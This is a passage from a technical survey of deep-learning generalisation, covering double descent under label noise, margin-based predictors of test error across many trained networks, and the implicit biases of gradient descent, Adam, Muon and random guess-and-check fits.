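Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure to describe the threshold without counting parameters. This is the largest number of examples on which the procedure reaches, on average, almost zero training error. It depends on the data and the training time as well as on the network. They conjectured that raising this complexity lowers the test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may raise the error when the two are close. The conjecture is informal because they had no principled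 way to define "almost zero" or "well above".

Their explanation is that at the threshold there is effectively only one way to fit the data. A network that can barely fit its training set has to distort its predictions everywhere to match a few wrong labels. A larger network has many perfect fits, and stochastic gradient descent finds one that fits the wrong labels and still does well on new data. They describe this as an intuition for deep networks, whereas the theory for linear models is well developed.

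The effect can be calculated for a linear model fitted to 100 training examples with random labels of +1 or −1 and p independent Gaussian features of variance 1. The features carry no information about the labels, so the best score for a new input is zero, and any other score is error from fitting the training labels. The average squared score on new inputs is p/(99 − p) for the least-squares solution when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) for the minimum-norm perfect fit when p is above 101. The last column of the table gives the approximate normalised margin divided by the typical length of the inputs.

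| Features | Mean squared score on new inputs | Relative margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | No perfect fit |
| 90 | 10 | No perfect fit |
| 110 | 11 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.095 |

Just above the threshold, fitting the labels requires large weights, so the contamination is large and the margin is small. With more features, smaller weights are enough, which makes a larger margin possible. The second descent is therefore compatible with the margin argument. But in this example the labels are random, and the classification error stays at 50% even though the relative margin more than triples, so a growing margin alone does not show that the classifier has learned anything.

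When 20% of the labels are wrong, the test error of some image networks rises again after the second descent, as the networks become very wide.

Near the threshold, even correct extra data can hurt, because it moves the peak to larger networks. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English and found sizes at which training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000. A higher loss does not show that the number of wrong predictions rose. For five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, they found a range of sizes at which doubling the number of training images did not lower the test error.

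### Disagreement about a peak without added noise

If only wrong labels cause the peak, a dataset without them should have none. The experiments disagree on this.

| Data, with no labels changed | Network | Training | Result as width grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer convolutional | 70 epochs, no augmentation | Error flat past the threshold (Poggio and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 4,000 epochs, augmentation | Plateau near the threshold (Nakkiran and colleagues) |
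| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 4,000 epochs, augmentation | Peak (Nakkiran and colleagues) |

Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, repeated such experiments with 0%, 10% and 20% random labels. They drew these labels from all ten classes, including the correct one, so at the 20% setting about 18% of all labels were wrong. They used stochastic gradient descent without data augmentation or explicit regularization.

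The first networks had two layers and trained on 4,000 MNIST images. With no random labels, the test error fell steadily as the networks became wider. The training error approached zero at a threshold of about 15 neurons, or roughly 12,000 parameters. With 10% or 20% random labels, a peak in the test error appeared near the threshold.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Gu and colleagues report a peak even without random labels, for both five-layer convolutional networks and ResNet18. They suggest that CIFAR-10 contains a larger share of wrong labels than MNIST, which would fit the steady fall on MNIST but does not account for the plateau that Nakkiran and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Earlier studies had found label errors in both datasets, so "0% noise" in all these experiments means only that nobody added wrong labels.

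Gu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs without augmentation, while Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18 for 4,000 epochs with augmentation. The two studies may also have measured different things. Gu and colleagues use "test error" and "test loss" for what appears to be the same curve, so their peak on unaltered CIFAR-10 may be a peak in the loss, which would not conflict with a flat classification error.

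The peak on CIFAR-100 is also hard to interpret. CIFAR-100's labels are more often wrong or ambiguous than CIFAR-10's, and it has only 500 training images for each of its 100 classes. Linear models can show a peak without any label noise if they cannot represent the true rule, and Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that the same is true of deep networks.

Later work treats the peak as less general. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also finds that adding label noise raises the peak and moves it to larger networks, but concludes that a peak at the threshold is not a universal feature of deep learning. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. It suggests early stopping and stochastic gradient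 descent as possible reasons.

### Where wide networks place mislabelled images

In the high-dimensional models, a wrong label does little harm because it affects a direction that new inputs barely share. Gu and colleagues looked for something similar in trained networks. For each mislabelled training image, they found the correctly labelled images with the most similar activations in the last hidden layer. They measured how often most of these neighbours belonged to the mislabelled image's true class. A high share would mean that the network fits the wrong label but still places the image near others that look like it.

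For the two-layer networks on MNIST, this share was around 70% before the threshold and rose to at least 85% in much wider networks, and test accuracy rose with it. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the share fell before the threshold and then recovered to about 60%.

In ResNet18, by contrast, the share fell to zero as the width approached the threshold and stayed there. The mislabelled images lay among images of the class they were wrongly labelled as. This contradicted the hypothesis that wide networks isolate wrong labels, at least in the last hidden layer. With random labels in the training data, the widest convolutional networks were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the ResNets. Isolation accompanied higher accuracy in these experiments, but Gu and colleagues changed the whole architecture, so the comparison does not show that isolation caused it.

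### Training time when some labels are wrong

Longer training also lets a network fit more examples, so the definition of effective model complexity predicts double descent over training time as well. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels and saw three patterns:

- In small networks, which never fitted the data, the test error kept falling.
- In medium-sized networks, which could barely fit it, the error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best.
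- In large networks, the error fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and then fell again.

In some settings with 10% wrong labels, the error at the end of training was lower than at the first minimum. The researchers concluded that early stopping helps only in a fairly narrow range of networks near the threshold.

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, examined smaller amounts of noise. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at several widths with up to 10% random labels and averaged each result over ten runs. Without added noise, the test error fell steadily at every width. Below 2.5% random labels, they never saw the error fall, rise and fall again. At 2.5%, the wider networks showed a small bump in test error, about as large as the error's usual fluctuations during training.

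The best time to stop training depended on the label noise. With 2.5% to 5% random labels, the standard-width network reached its lowest error at the end of training. For a network about one and a half times as wide, this range extended to 7.5%. At 10%, the first minimum was lower for both networks, so early stopping was better even though both could easily fit the data. This disagrees with the claim that early stopping helps only near the threshold. Differences between the two studies, including their optimisers, may explain the disagreement.

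Stephenson and Lee attribute the second fall to the order in which a network learns features. In their linear model, gradient descent learns the features with the most variation first, and label noise affects only these. Features with less variation are informative and free of noise, but the model learns them late. The error can therefore rise while the model fits the noise, then fall once it learns these features.

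To test this idea, they kept only the 100 directions of greatest variation in the training images, which account for 90% of the total variance. ResNet18 could still fit the mislabelled data, but the rise and second fall disappeared. The test error was higher than with the full images, as one would expect if the discarded features were informative.

In another experiment, they trained ResNet18 normally up to a given epoch and then replaced its last-layer weights with values from a formula for the fully trained layer. The formula approximates the cross-entropy loss by a least-squares problem. This removed the double descent at every noise level they tried, from 0% to 40%. The replacement also gave a lower test error than normal training when some labels were random, and about the same test error when none were.

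Stephenson and Lee regard this as a counterexample to the conjecture about effective model complexity. It is also relevant to the margin argument. The last layer of a standard ResNet18 receives 512 features, far fewer than the 50,000 training images, so a least-squares fit to these features need not match every label. The lower error therefore did not require a last layer with the largest margin, though gradient descent had still trained all the earlier layers.

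### More data with the same share of wrong labels

Overfitting is benign if the harm from wrong labels disappears as the dataset grows, but none of these experiments shows whether that happens. Mallinar and colleagues tested this in 2022 by flipping a fixed share of the training labels, increasing the number of examples and measuring the error on correctly labelled test data. They trained a large ResNet to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, continuing until it fitted every training label.

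With more training data, the error approached a limit above zero, which seemed to grow in proportion to the share of flipped labels, with a slope of about one. If 10% of the training labels were flipped, the error on clean test labels would be about 10%, the same as for the nearest-neighbour rule. Overfitting was tempered, in the sense introduced earlier. Mallinar and colleagues found the same with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and even with a three-layer network whose inputs came from a ten-dimensional sphere and all belonged to one class.

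ResNets learned to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. When training stopped at the best point, their test error approached zero as the data grew, even with many flipped labels. When training continued to a perfect fit, test error quickly levelled off above zero, at a value that rose roughly in proportion to the share of flipped labels. A simpler network on a two-class version of MNIST showed the same contrast between stopping after one epoch and training until it fitted every label.

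In another experiment, Mallinar and colleagues trained a ReLU network with the square loss to predict the constant 1 plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. No predictor can have an expected squared error below 1 on new data. Early in training, the training and test losses fell together, and the test loss nearly reached 1. Once the training loss dropped below 1, the network had to be fitting noise, and its test loss rose from then on. With more training data, the final test loss levelled off above 1.

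Animals and vehicles are easy to tell apart, so the data source essentially meets the hard-margin condition even with 10% of the labels flipped at random. The interpolating ResNet still had an excess error that more data did not remove. This suggests that the margin argument needs training data with few wrong labels, and not only label probabilities far from one half. The small number of wrong labels in the unaltered datasets would then explain why fitting them does so little damage.

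Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of moderate size and leave open whether networks trained to a perfect fit overfit benignly on other tasks. Their early-stopped ResNets also had the advantage of stopping at the best moment. In practice, people often stop training once the held-out error has not improved for a few epochs. Stephenson and Lee point out that this rule can end training too soon when the error would later fall a second time. In their experiments, this second fall happened mainly when a few per cent of the labels were random.

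## Comparisons of margin and test error across many trained networks

If a large margin keeps test error low, networks with larger margins should make fewer errors on new data than other networks that fit their training data equally well. To test this, researchers train hundreds or thousands of networks that differ in size, settings or data. They compute a margin from each network and its training set, and check how well the margin predicts the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. When all the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, ranking them by this gap is the same as ranking them by test error.

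The usual score is Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of all pairs of networks that the margin puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and −1 means the network with the larger margin always does worse. With a score of 0.24, the margin orders 62% of the pairs correctly.

### Output, hidden and input margins

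The output margin is the difference between class scores that appears in margin bounds for deep networks. The input margin is the shortest distance in pixel space from an image to a point where the network changes its decision. A hidden margin is the corresponding distance in the space of a hidden layer's activations. Nobody can compute these distances exactly for a deep network, so researchers usually approximate them by dividing the output margin by the length of its gradient with respect to the input or the activations. For a linear classifier, this gives the exact distance to the boundary.

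Like output margins, hidden margins depend on the scale of the weights. Multiplying the weights of one layer in a ReLU network by 10 and dividing those of the next layer by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but makes the hidden margins between the two layers 10 times as large. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) correct for this by dividing each hidden margin by the square root of the total variance of that layer's activations. Input margins need no correction, because all the networks receive the same images.

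Whether larger margins accompany lower test error can depend on which margin is measured and how it is normalised. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 to 10,000 neurons on MNIST. Wider networks made fewer errors on held-out images and had larger input margins. Their hidden margins shrank with width when he normalised them by the variance, and stayed roughly constant beyond a certain width when he did not.

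### Margin distributions at several layers

The strongest evidence for a link came from the 2018 study by Jiang and colleagues, who trained 756 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying width, normalisation layers, weight decay, data augmentation and other settings. For each network, they measured the margins of the training images at the input and at three hidden layers. They summarised the margins at each layer with five numbers: the three quartiles and two values near the ends of the range. They then predicted the generalization gap using a linear regression on the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

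The table gives the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explained (R²) for held-out networks.

| Margins used | Convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | ResNets, CIFAR-10 | ResNets, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five statistics at four layers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| The same without normalisation | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Five statistics at the best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
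| The best single statistic at four layers | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

For the convolutional networks, output margins normalised by spectral norms, as in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, reached 0.70.

These results show that margins can help predict test error, but not that larger margins go with lower error. The regression is fitted to networks whose gap is already known, and its coefficients for a layer's margins can be positive or negative. In one comparison of three networks, the hidden margins grew as test accuracy rose from 55% to 85%, while the input margins shrank slightly. The networks also differed in training accuracy, which affects the gap directly.

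### More than 10,000 networks and seven training settings

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), a larger study from the following year, avoided some of these weaknesses. It compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. The main analysis used 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each. The researchers stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01, and they did not use regression. They replaced the smallest output margin with the 10th percentile of the margins, which is more robust.

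The table gives the rank correlations for networks that differ in only one setting and for all the networks together. A positive number means a larger margin, or a smaller bound, goes with a smaller gap.

| Setting that varies | Output margin | Spectral margin bound |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Dropout | −0.59 | −0.76 |
| Learning rate | 0.23 | −0.67 |
| Depth | 0.76 | −0.91 |
| Optimiser | 0.22 | −0.13 |
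| Weight decay | −0.21 | −0.07 |
| Width | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| All | 0.12 | −0.54 |

The output margin did little better than chance overall. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the gap between training and test error but also reduced the margin. A measure that captured only a network's depth and otherwise guessed at random would have scored 0.36. The best measures, which reflect how much the weights can change before training errors appear, scored up to 0.48.

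The spectral bound was wrong more often than right. Its product of spectral norms tends to grow with depth, whereas the deeper networks in this study had smaller gaps. The stopping rule may also have contributed. In a ten-class network, an example with a loss of exactly 0.01 has an output margin between 4.6 and 6.8. Because every network was stopped at that average loss, typical output margins could vary only a little, so most of the variation in the bound probably comes from the size of the weights.

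Averages over many networks can hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures, derived from those in the 2019 study, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each measure had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

### The NeurIPS 2020 competition

In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) invited researchers to propose measures that predict how well networks classify unseen data. According to Mouton, the competition used 550 networks in eight groups, each trained on one image dataset to at least 99% training accuracy. Entrants could develop their measures on four of the groups, and the organisers ranked the measures on the other four.

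The competition's score measures how much can be inferred about which of two networks has the larger gap from how the proposed measure ranks them, when two of the training settings are fixed. The score is the worst case over all pairs of settings and runs from 0 to 100. It ignores direction, so a measure that always ranks the networks in the wrong order scores as well as one that always ranks them correctly.

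The winning team, Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma, scored 22.9 on the four hidden groups. Their method combined how tightly each class clusters inside the network with how accurately the network classifies blends of two training images from the same class. They also entered two measures based on hidden-layer margins for blended or altered training images. These scored 31.6 and 30.1 on the public groups, but only 13.9 and 9.3 on the hidden ones.

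*Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) later compared several kinds of margin on the same networks. The table gives the rank correlation between average margin and test accuracy.

| Training data | Input margin | Hidden margin, first layer | Hidden margin, all layers | Constrained input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
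| SVHN | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| CINIC-10, without it | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Oxford Flowers | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The ordinary input margin, the most direct counterpart of the distance in a support vector machine, was the weakest predictor. Hidden margins did better, but the best layer differed from group to group, and Mouton found no way to choose it in advance. He also replaced the usual approximation of the distances with a slower, more accurate calculation. This raised the average for the first hidden layer only from 0.51 to 0.53 at best, so measurement error does not explain the failures.

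The constrained margin in the last column is measured by moving an image only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. Mouton and colleagues reason that the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction in which real images never vary, such as brightening MNIST's border pixels, which are always black. When they measured distances along directions with less variation instead, the correlation fell, and in one group it became negative.

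This result offers some support for the second step of the margin argument, though for a different margin. In the solvable models, wrong labels did little harm when the network fitted them using directions along which new inputs have only small components, and a distance measured along the main directions largely excludes those directions. But no theorem shows that gradient descent increases the constrained margin. The measure is also less reliable for comparing networks of different depths, since the CIFAR-10 networks with two and six convolutional layers followed separate trends.

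### How corrupted examples change the margin

Wrong labels and meaningless images both produce small margins, but they do not reduce accuracy equally. In his MNIST experiments, Mouton either mislabeled 20% of the training images or replaced 20% of them with random noise. Nearly all the networks still fitted every training example.

Wrong labels shrank the input margins of the correctly labelled images at every width and clearly raised the error on held-out images. One would expect this if mislabelled images often lie close to images of their true class. However, the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour with another label explained only 17% of the variation in margins on MNIST, and 11% in similar experiments on CIFAR-10. The measured margins were far smaller than these distances would allow.

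The noise images had small margins, even though they lay far from all the other images. They hardly affected the margins of the real images in wide networks, and they did not noticeably raise the error. The average margin can therefore fall for a reason unrelated to test performance. Mouton concludes that such averages may mislead when the networks being compared have learned different shares of unusual examples.

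This problem affects the smallest margin even more, because a single strange image can determine it. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) instead examines the margins of all the training images. It compared 100 networks on a two-class version of CIFAR that differed only in the size of their random starting weights. The area under the curve of the margin distribution predicted test error well, and the more accurate networks had larger normalised margins.

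The proofs about gradient descent concern the smallest margin, while the quantities that best predict test error summarise many margins. This leaves a gap between the first two steps of the argument. Margin bounds close only part of it, because raising the smallest margin need not improve the rest of the distribution.

### Measures that change when the test error does not

Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many of these measures are fragile. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on Fashion-MNIST and measured its path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. They also divided this norm by the margin.

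With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started at about 100,000 on small training sets and fell as the training set grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and did not steadily rise or fall. Reducing Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten raised it above 100,000. The path norm divided by the margin shifted in a similar way, while the test error barely changed. In a two-class version of the task, the same change of learning rate reversed whether the path norm rose or fell as the number of wrong labels increased.

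One objection is that a good measure should depend on the optimiser, because different optimisers find different classifiers. The theorems mentioned earlier link Adam to margins in other norms. Zhang and Louis accept this, but reply that a measure should not change by orders of magnitude when the test error barely changes. As an alternative, they compute a bound from the probability that random weights fit the training labels. This bound tracked the difficulty of the datasets well, although it does not depend on the optimiser.

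### Why these correlations do not settle the question

A training setting can change both the margin and the test error even if neither affects the other. In the experiment with 100 networks, larger starting weights were associated with smaller margins and higher error, but the starting weights may have caused both. Holding settings fixed reduces this problem. On the competition's scale of 0 to 100, the output margin in the 2019 study scored 0.5, compared with 5.4 for the best measure based on disturbing the weights.

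A more direct test is to enlarge the margin deliberately. According to Mouton, Gamaleldin Elsayed and co-authors added a term to the loss that rewards larger margins. The margins grew, and accuracy improved when some training labels were wrong, but it did not improve significantly on ordinary data. This result is hard to interpret because, as Jiang and colleagues pointed out in 2019, an explicit penalty may add nothing if the training algorithm already has the same effect implicitly, and nobody can simply switch that effect off.

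Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, suggests testing such ideas by looking for the specific patterns they predict. For implicit regularization, his example is a normalised margin that keeps growing after the training error reaches zero. Lyu and Li observed this growth on MNIST, but test error did not fall, so their result supports only the first step of the argument, that gradient descent increases the margin.

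Defenders of the argument can also reply that most of these networks were far from meeting the theorems' conditions. An average loss of 0.01 over 50,000 images gives a total loss of 500, while the proofs for deep networks apply once the total falls below about 0.69. Many of the networks also used dropout, batch normalisation or Adam.

A stronger reply is that the argument does not depend on ranking good networks. It contrasts the fits that gradient descent finds with the many bad fits it avoids, and these comparisons include few bad fits. Width is the setting closest to the original claim about the number of parameters, and it had little effect on the gap in the 2019 study. Even the true gap, with random errors of about two percentage points added, would have scored only 0.36 for width, so the output margin's score of 0.13 is weak evidence either way. But on this reading, the margin does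 not explain why one trained network is more accurate than another, a question that Poggio and colleagues had already left open in 2018.

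## Replacing gradient descent with other ways of fitting the data

If the bias of gradient descent prevents overfitting, fitting the same network to the same data by another method should give a worse classifier. Comparing trained networks cannot test this, because they were all trained with some form of gradient descent. Researchers have therefore studied optimisers that favour other margins, and have also drawn random weights, without using an optimiser, until a network fitted the training set.

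### A margin measured by the largest weight

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Sign gradient descent ignores the size of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. Suppose the only training example is (1, 2), with a positive label, and the weights start at zero. The gradient for the second weight is always twice that for the first, so gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (1, 2), while sign gradient descent moves them in the direction (1, 1).

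Both directions maximise a margin, but for different measures of the size of the weights. Among weight vectors of Euclidean length 1, the one along (1, 2) gives the example the highest score, about 2.24. If instead neither weight may exceed 1 in absolute value, (1, 1) gives the highest score, 3. The two classifiers put the new input (3, −2) in different classes, because its score is −1 with weights (1, 2) and +1 with weights (1, 1).

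Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. To update the weight, it divides the first average by the square root of the second and multiplies this ratio by the step size. When the gradient changes slowly, the ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam behaves much like sign gradient descent. In the example, the factor of two between the gradients cancels, and Adam also moves in the direction (1, 1).

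Theorists have disagreed about which margin Adam maximises. In 2021, Wang and co-authors proved that Adam is biased towards the Euclidean margin in homogeneous networks. Their version of Adam adds a small constant to the denominator, as practical versions do to avoid dividing by zero. As the loss approaches zero, the gradients shrink far below this constant, and Adam turns into a form of gradient descent. Later researchers left out the constant, on the grounds that it is negligible throughout a normal training run, and found a bias towards the largest-weight margin.

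*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* extends the largest-weight result from linear classifiers to networks. The theorem requires smooth activations, which excludes the ReLU, and step sizes that shrink quickly. It also assumes that the direction of the weights converges. Ji and Telgarsky proved this for gradient descent, but nobody has proved it for Adam in general.

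The same paper covers Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Muon takes the running average of the gradient and makes all its singular values equal, so a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 becomes one with entries 1 and 1. Under similar assumptions, it leads to a KKT point of a margin problem where a network's size is the largest spectral norm of any layer. For a linear classifier with two classes, the weight matrix has one row, so this margin is the Euclidean margin.

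### Adam's bias depends on the learning-rate schedule

In practice, people often keep the step size constant or reduce it slowly. Gronich and Vardi showed in *Watch Your Step* (November 2026) that Adam can lose its bias towards any fixed margin with such step sizes.

The reason is that Adam's average of squared gradients discounts old values at a fixed rate, set by the parameter β₂. Late in training, large steps would make the loss and its gradients shrink faster than this rate. Old gradients would then keep dominating the average, and the ratios between the denominators of different weights would settle at values that depend on the history of the run. From then on, Adam would act like gradient descent with a separate step size for each weight, and the ratios between these step sizes would stay fixed.

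For step sizes proportional to t^α and a network homogeneous of order L, Gronich and Vardi distinguish three ranges. The result in the middle column also requires the gradient's direction to converge, with no weight's share of it going to zero.

| Order L | Largest-weight margin | Largest-weight margin, with the extra condition | No fixed margin in deep linear networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | α below −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | Above 0 |
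| 3 | α below −0.67 | −0.67 to −0.17 | Above −0.17 |
| 10 | α below −0.9 | −0.9 to −0.4 | Above −0.4 |

A constant step size corresponds to α = 0, so it falls in the last column for every L above 2. A step size that shrinks like 1/√t falls in the middle column for every L of 2 or more.

Gronich and Vardi prove the negative result using a linear network with two inputs and one neuron per layer. With two fixed training examples, changing only the starting weights moves the final direction continuously over a wide range. The only fixed measure of weight size that can account for all these final directions is a constant, which is the same for all weights. For wider linear networks, they rule out every convex measure, including all squared norms. By contrast, gradient flow always reaches the largest Euclidean margin in a fully connected linear network once it has separated the data.

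They also show that every limiting direction in the last range satisfies the first-order conditions for a weighted Euclidean margin, with weights that depend on the particular run. This holds for ReLU networks too.

Adam may also reach the late phase of training much sooner than gradient descent. Beyond the first range, its loss falls exponentially at a rate that depends almost entirely on β₂. With the common value of 0.999, the loss falls by a factor of ten about every 4,600 steps in the idealised full-batch model. For gradient descent on a linear classifier, reducing the loss by another factor of ten takes ten times as many total steps.

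### Small batches can change the margin or prevent a fit

Most of these theorems assume that every step uses the whole training set. Using a few examples at a time matters more for sign-based methods than for gradient descent, because sign-based methods discard the size of each gradient coordinate. Suppose the training set has two positive examples, (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The weights (1, 1) classify both correctly, and sign gradient descent starting from zero finds them if it uses both examples in each step. If it uses one at a time, the first example moves the weights along (1, −1) and the second moves them along (−1, 1). The weights then always have the form (s, −s), which gives the examples scores of 3s and −3s, so the method never classifies both correctly.

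In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, Li, Tang and Zou (2026) analysed this problem for linear classifiers with several classes. Steepest descent methods move in the direction that decreases the loss fastest under a chosen norm. The versions they studied normalise each step and include sign gradient descent and Muon. For versions without momentum, they could guarantee a correct fit on every separable dataset only when each step used all the data, and they give a counterexample for smaller batches.

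Momentum averages the gradients of successive batches before the method discards their size. The classifier then reaches an approximately maximal margin, and the gap shrinks as the batches grow or the average covers more steps. Variance reduction, which corrects each small-batch gradient using an occasional full gradient, restores the full-batch margin exactly for any batch size. Both remedies slow convergence. Li and colleagues describe a dataset on which the method, with one example per step and no momentum, converges to a fundamentally different solution. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent is more robust. Earlier work had shown that it keeps the Euclidean max-margin direction if its steps are small enough.

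### What this means for networks trained with Adam

Adam and its variants train most large language models and vision transformers, so proofs about gradient descent are of little help in predicting which fit these networks reach. AdamW, a common variant, adds weight decay, which has its own effect on the fit. According to Gronich and Vardi, Xie and Li showed in 2024 that when AdamW converges, its final weights satisfy the conditions for minimising the loss with a cap on the largest weight.

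Networks trained with other methods can still avoid overfitting. Nakkiran and colleagues used Adam for most of the ResNets whose test error fell again beyond the interpolation threshold. An older paper, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, compared 11 gradient-based methods and 2 others on one image network. Test accuracy varied by method, but every trained network did far better than a linear model. The Euclidean margin is therefore not essential for good performance, although each of these optimisers may favour some other useful property.

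### Guess and check

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) goes further by removing the optimiser. Its method, called guess and check, repeatedly draws random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly. This samples at random from all the weights that fit the data, without favouring large margins.

On small tasks, these networks generalised about as well as trained ones with a similar normalised loss. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalising well doesn't require the implicit regularization of gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis: among the weights that fit the training data, those that do well on new data fill a much larger volume than those that do badly. If so, any method that isn't biased towards bad fits would probably find a good one.

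Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce large scores, so the loss and its gradients become tiny as soon as the network fits the data. Stochastic gradient descent then almost stops while the margin is still small. Guess and check is unaffected because the scale of the weights does not change the network's decisions.

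Peleg and Hein showed the effect using 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7 and LeNet, a small image network. With each method, they collected 2,000 networks that fit the images perfectly, training without weight decay or data augmentation.

| Method | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, weights start between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, standard starting scale | 96.3% |

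They also used networks from guess and check as starting points for training. These networks already fitted every training example, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. Their final accuracy was about the same as that of networks trained from ordinary random weights. Because the architecture and the training images stayed the same, this is direct evidence that gradient descent tends toward fits with higher test accuracy.

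### Width and depth with random fits

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of three networks (LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet), using up to 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10. As the networks became wider, trained networks became more accurate, while the accuracy of random fits stayed about the same. The probability that random weights fit the data did not change. The estimated distance to the decision boundary rose strongly with width for trained LeNets but only slightly for random ones.

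In these experiments, gradient descent found larger margins in wider networks, and accuracy rose with them. This supports the margin argument as an explanation of why wider networks improve. But the original puzzle was why extra parameters do no harm, and they did no harm to random fits either. This weakens the argument, because gradient descent is not needed to explain why wider networks do not get worse.

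As Peleg and Hein added layers, randomly sampled networks that fit the data became less accurate, and networks trained by gradient descent either got worse or stayed the same. They attribute this to the architecture, since added depth hurt both methods, but they do not claim that depth is harmful with more data.

The two groups also disagree about width. Chiang and colleagues reported that greater width helps random fits. They compared networks that had a similar loss after dividing each network's scores by the product of its layers' norms. Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how steeply the score changes with the input, and the trend reversed. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

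### From 32 training images to 600

Guess and check is feasible only for tiny training sets. A function that labels two classes at random fits 16 examples once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 examples once in about 4.3 billion. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, even with two classes, the expected number of attempts would have about 15,000 digits. In practice, the number of attempts also grows exponentially with the number of examples for networks, even though they are not random functions.

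Physicists get around this with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which makes a random walk through the weights and steers away from accuracies it has already visited often. How much steering it needs to visit all accuracies equally shows how many weight settings have each accuracy. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025) applied a version of the algorithm to networks with up to a million parameters. In the journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), the typical network with a low training loss generally did better than networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. The advantage was larger in narrow networks.

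This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein, but those experiments used much larger training sets. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested sizes in between. They trained networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1 on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes, and estimated the most common test accuracy among all perfect fits. The longest estimate took 645 hours. The table gives test errors for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights.

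| Training images | MNIST, random fit | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random fit | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71.5% | 41.3% | 68.3% | 41.2% |
| 300 | 33.4% | 16.8% | 37.9% | 23.5% |
| 600 | 25.0% | 11.5% | 32.7% | 23.6% |

The advantage of training shrinks from 30 to 14 percentage points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the algorithm matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Most of their networks showed a similar trend, though for a deeper network on MNIST the advantage grew again between 300 and 600 images.

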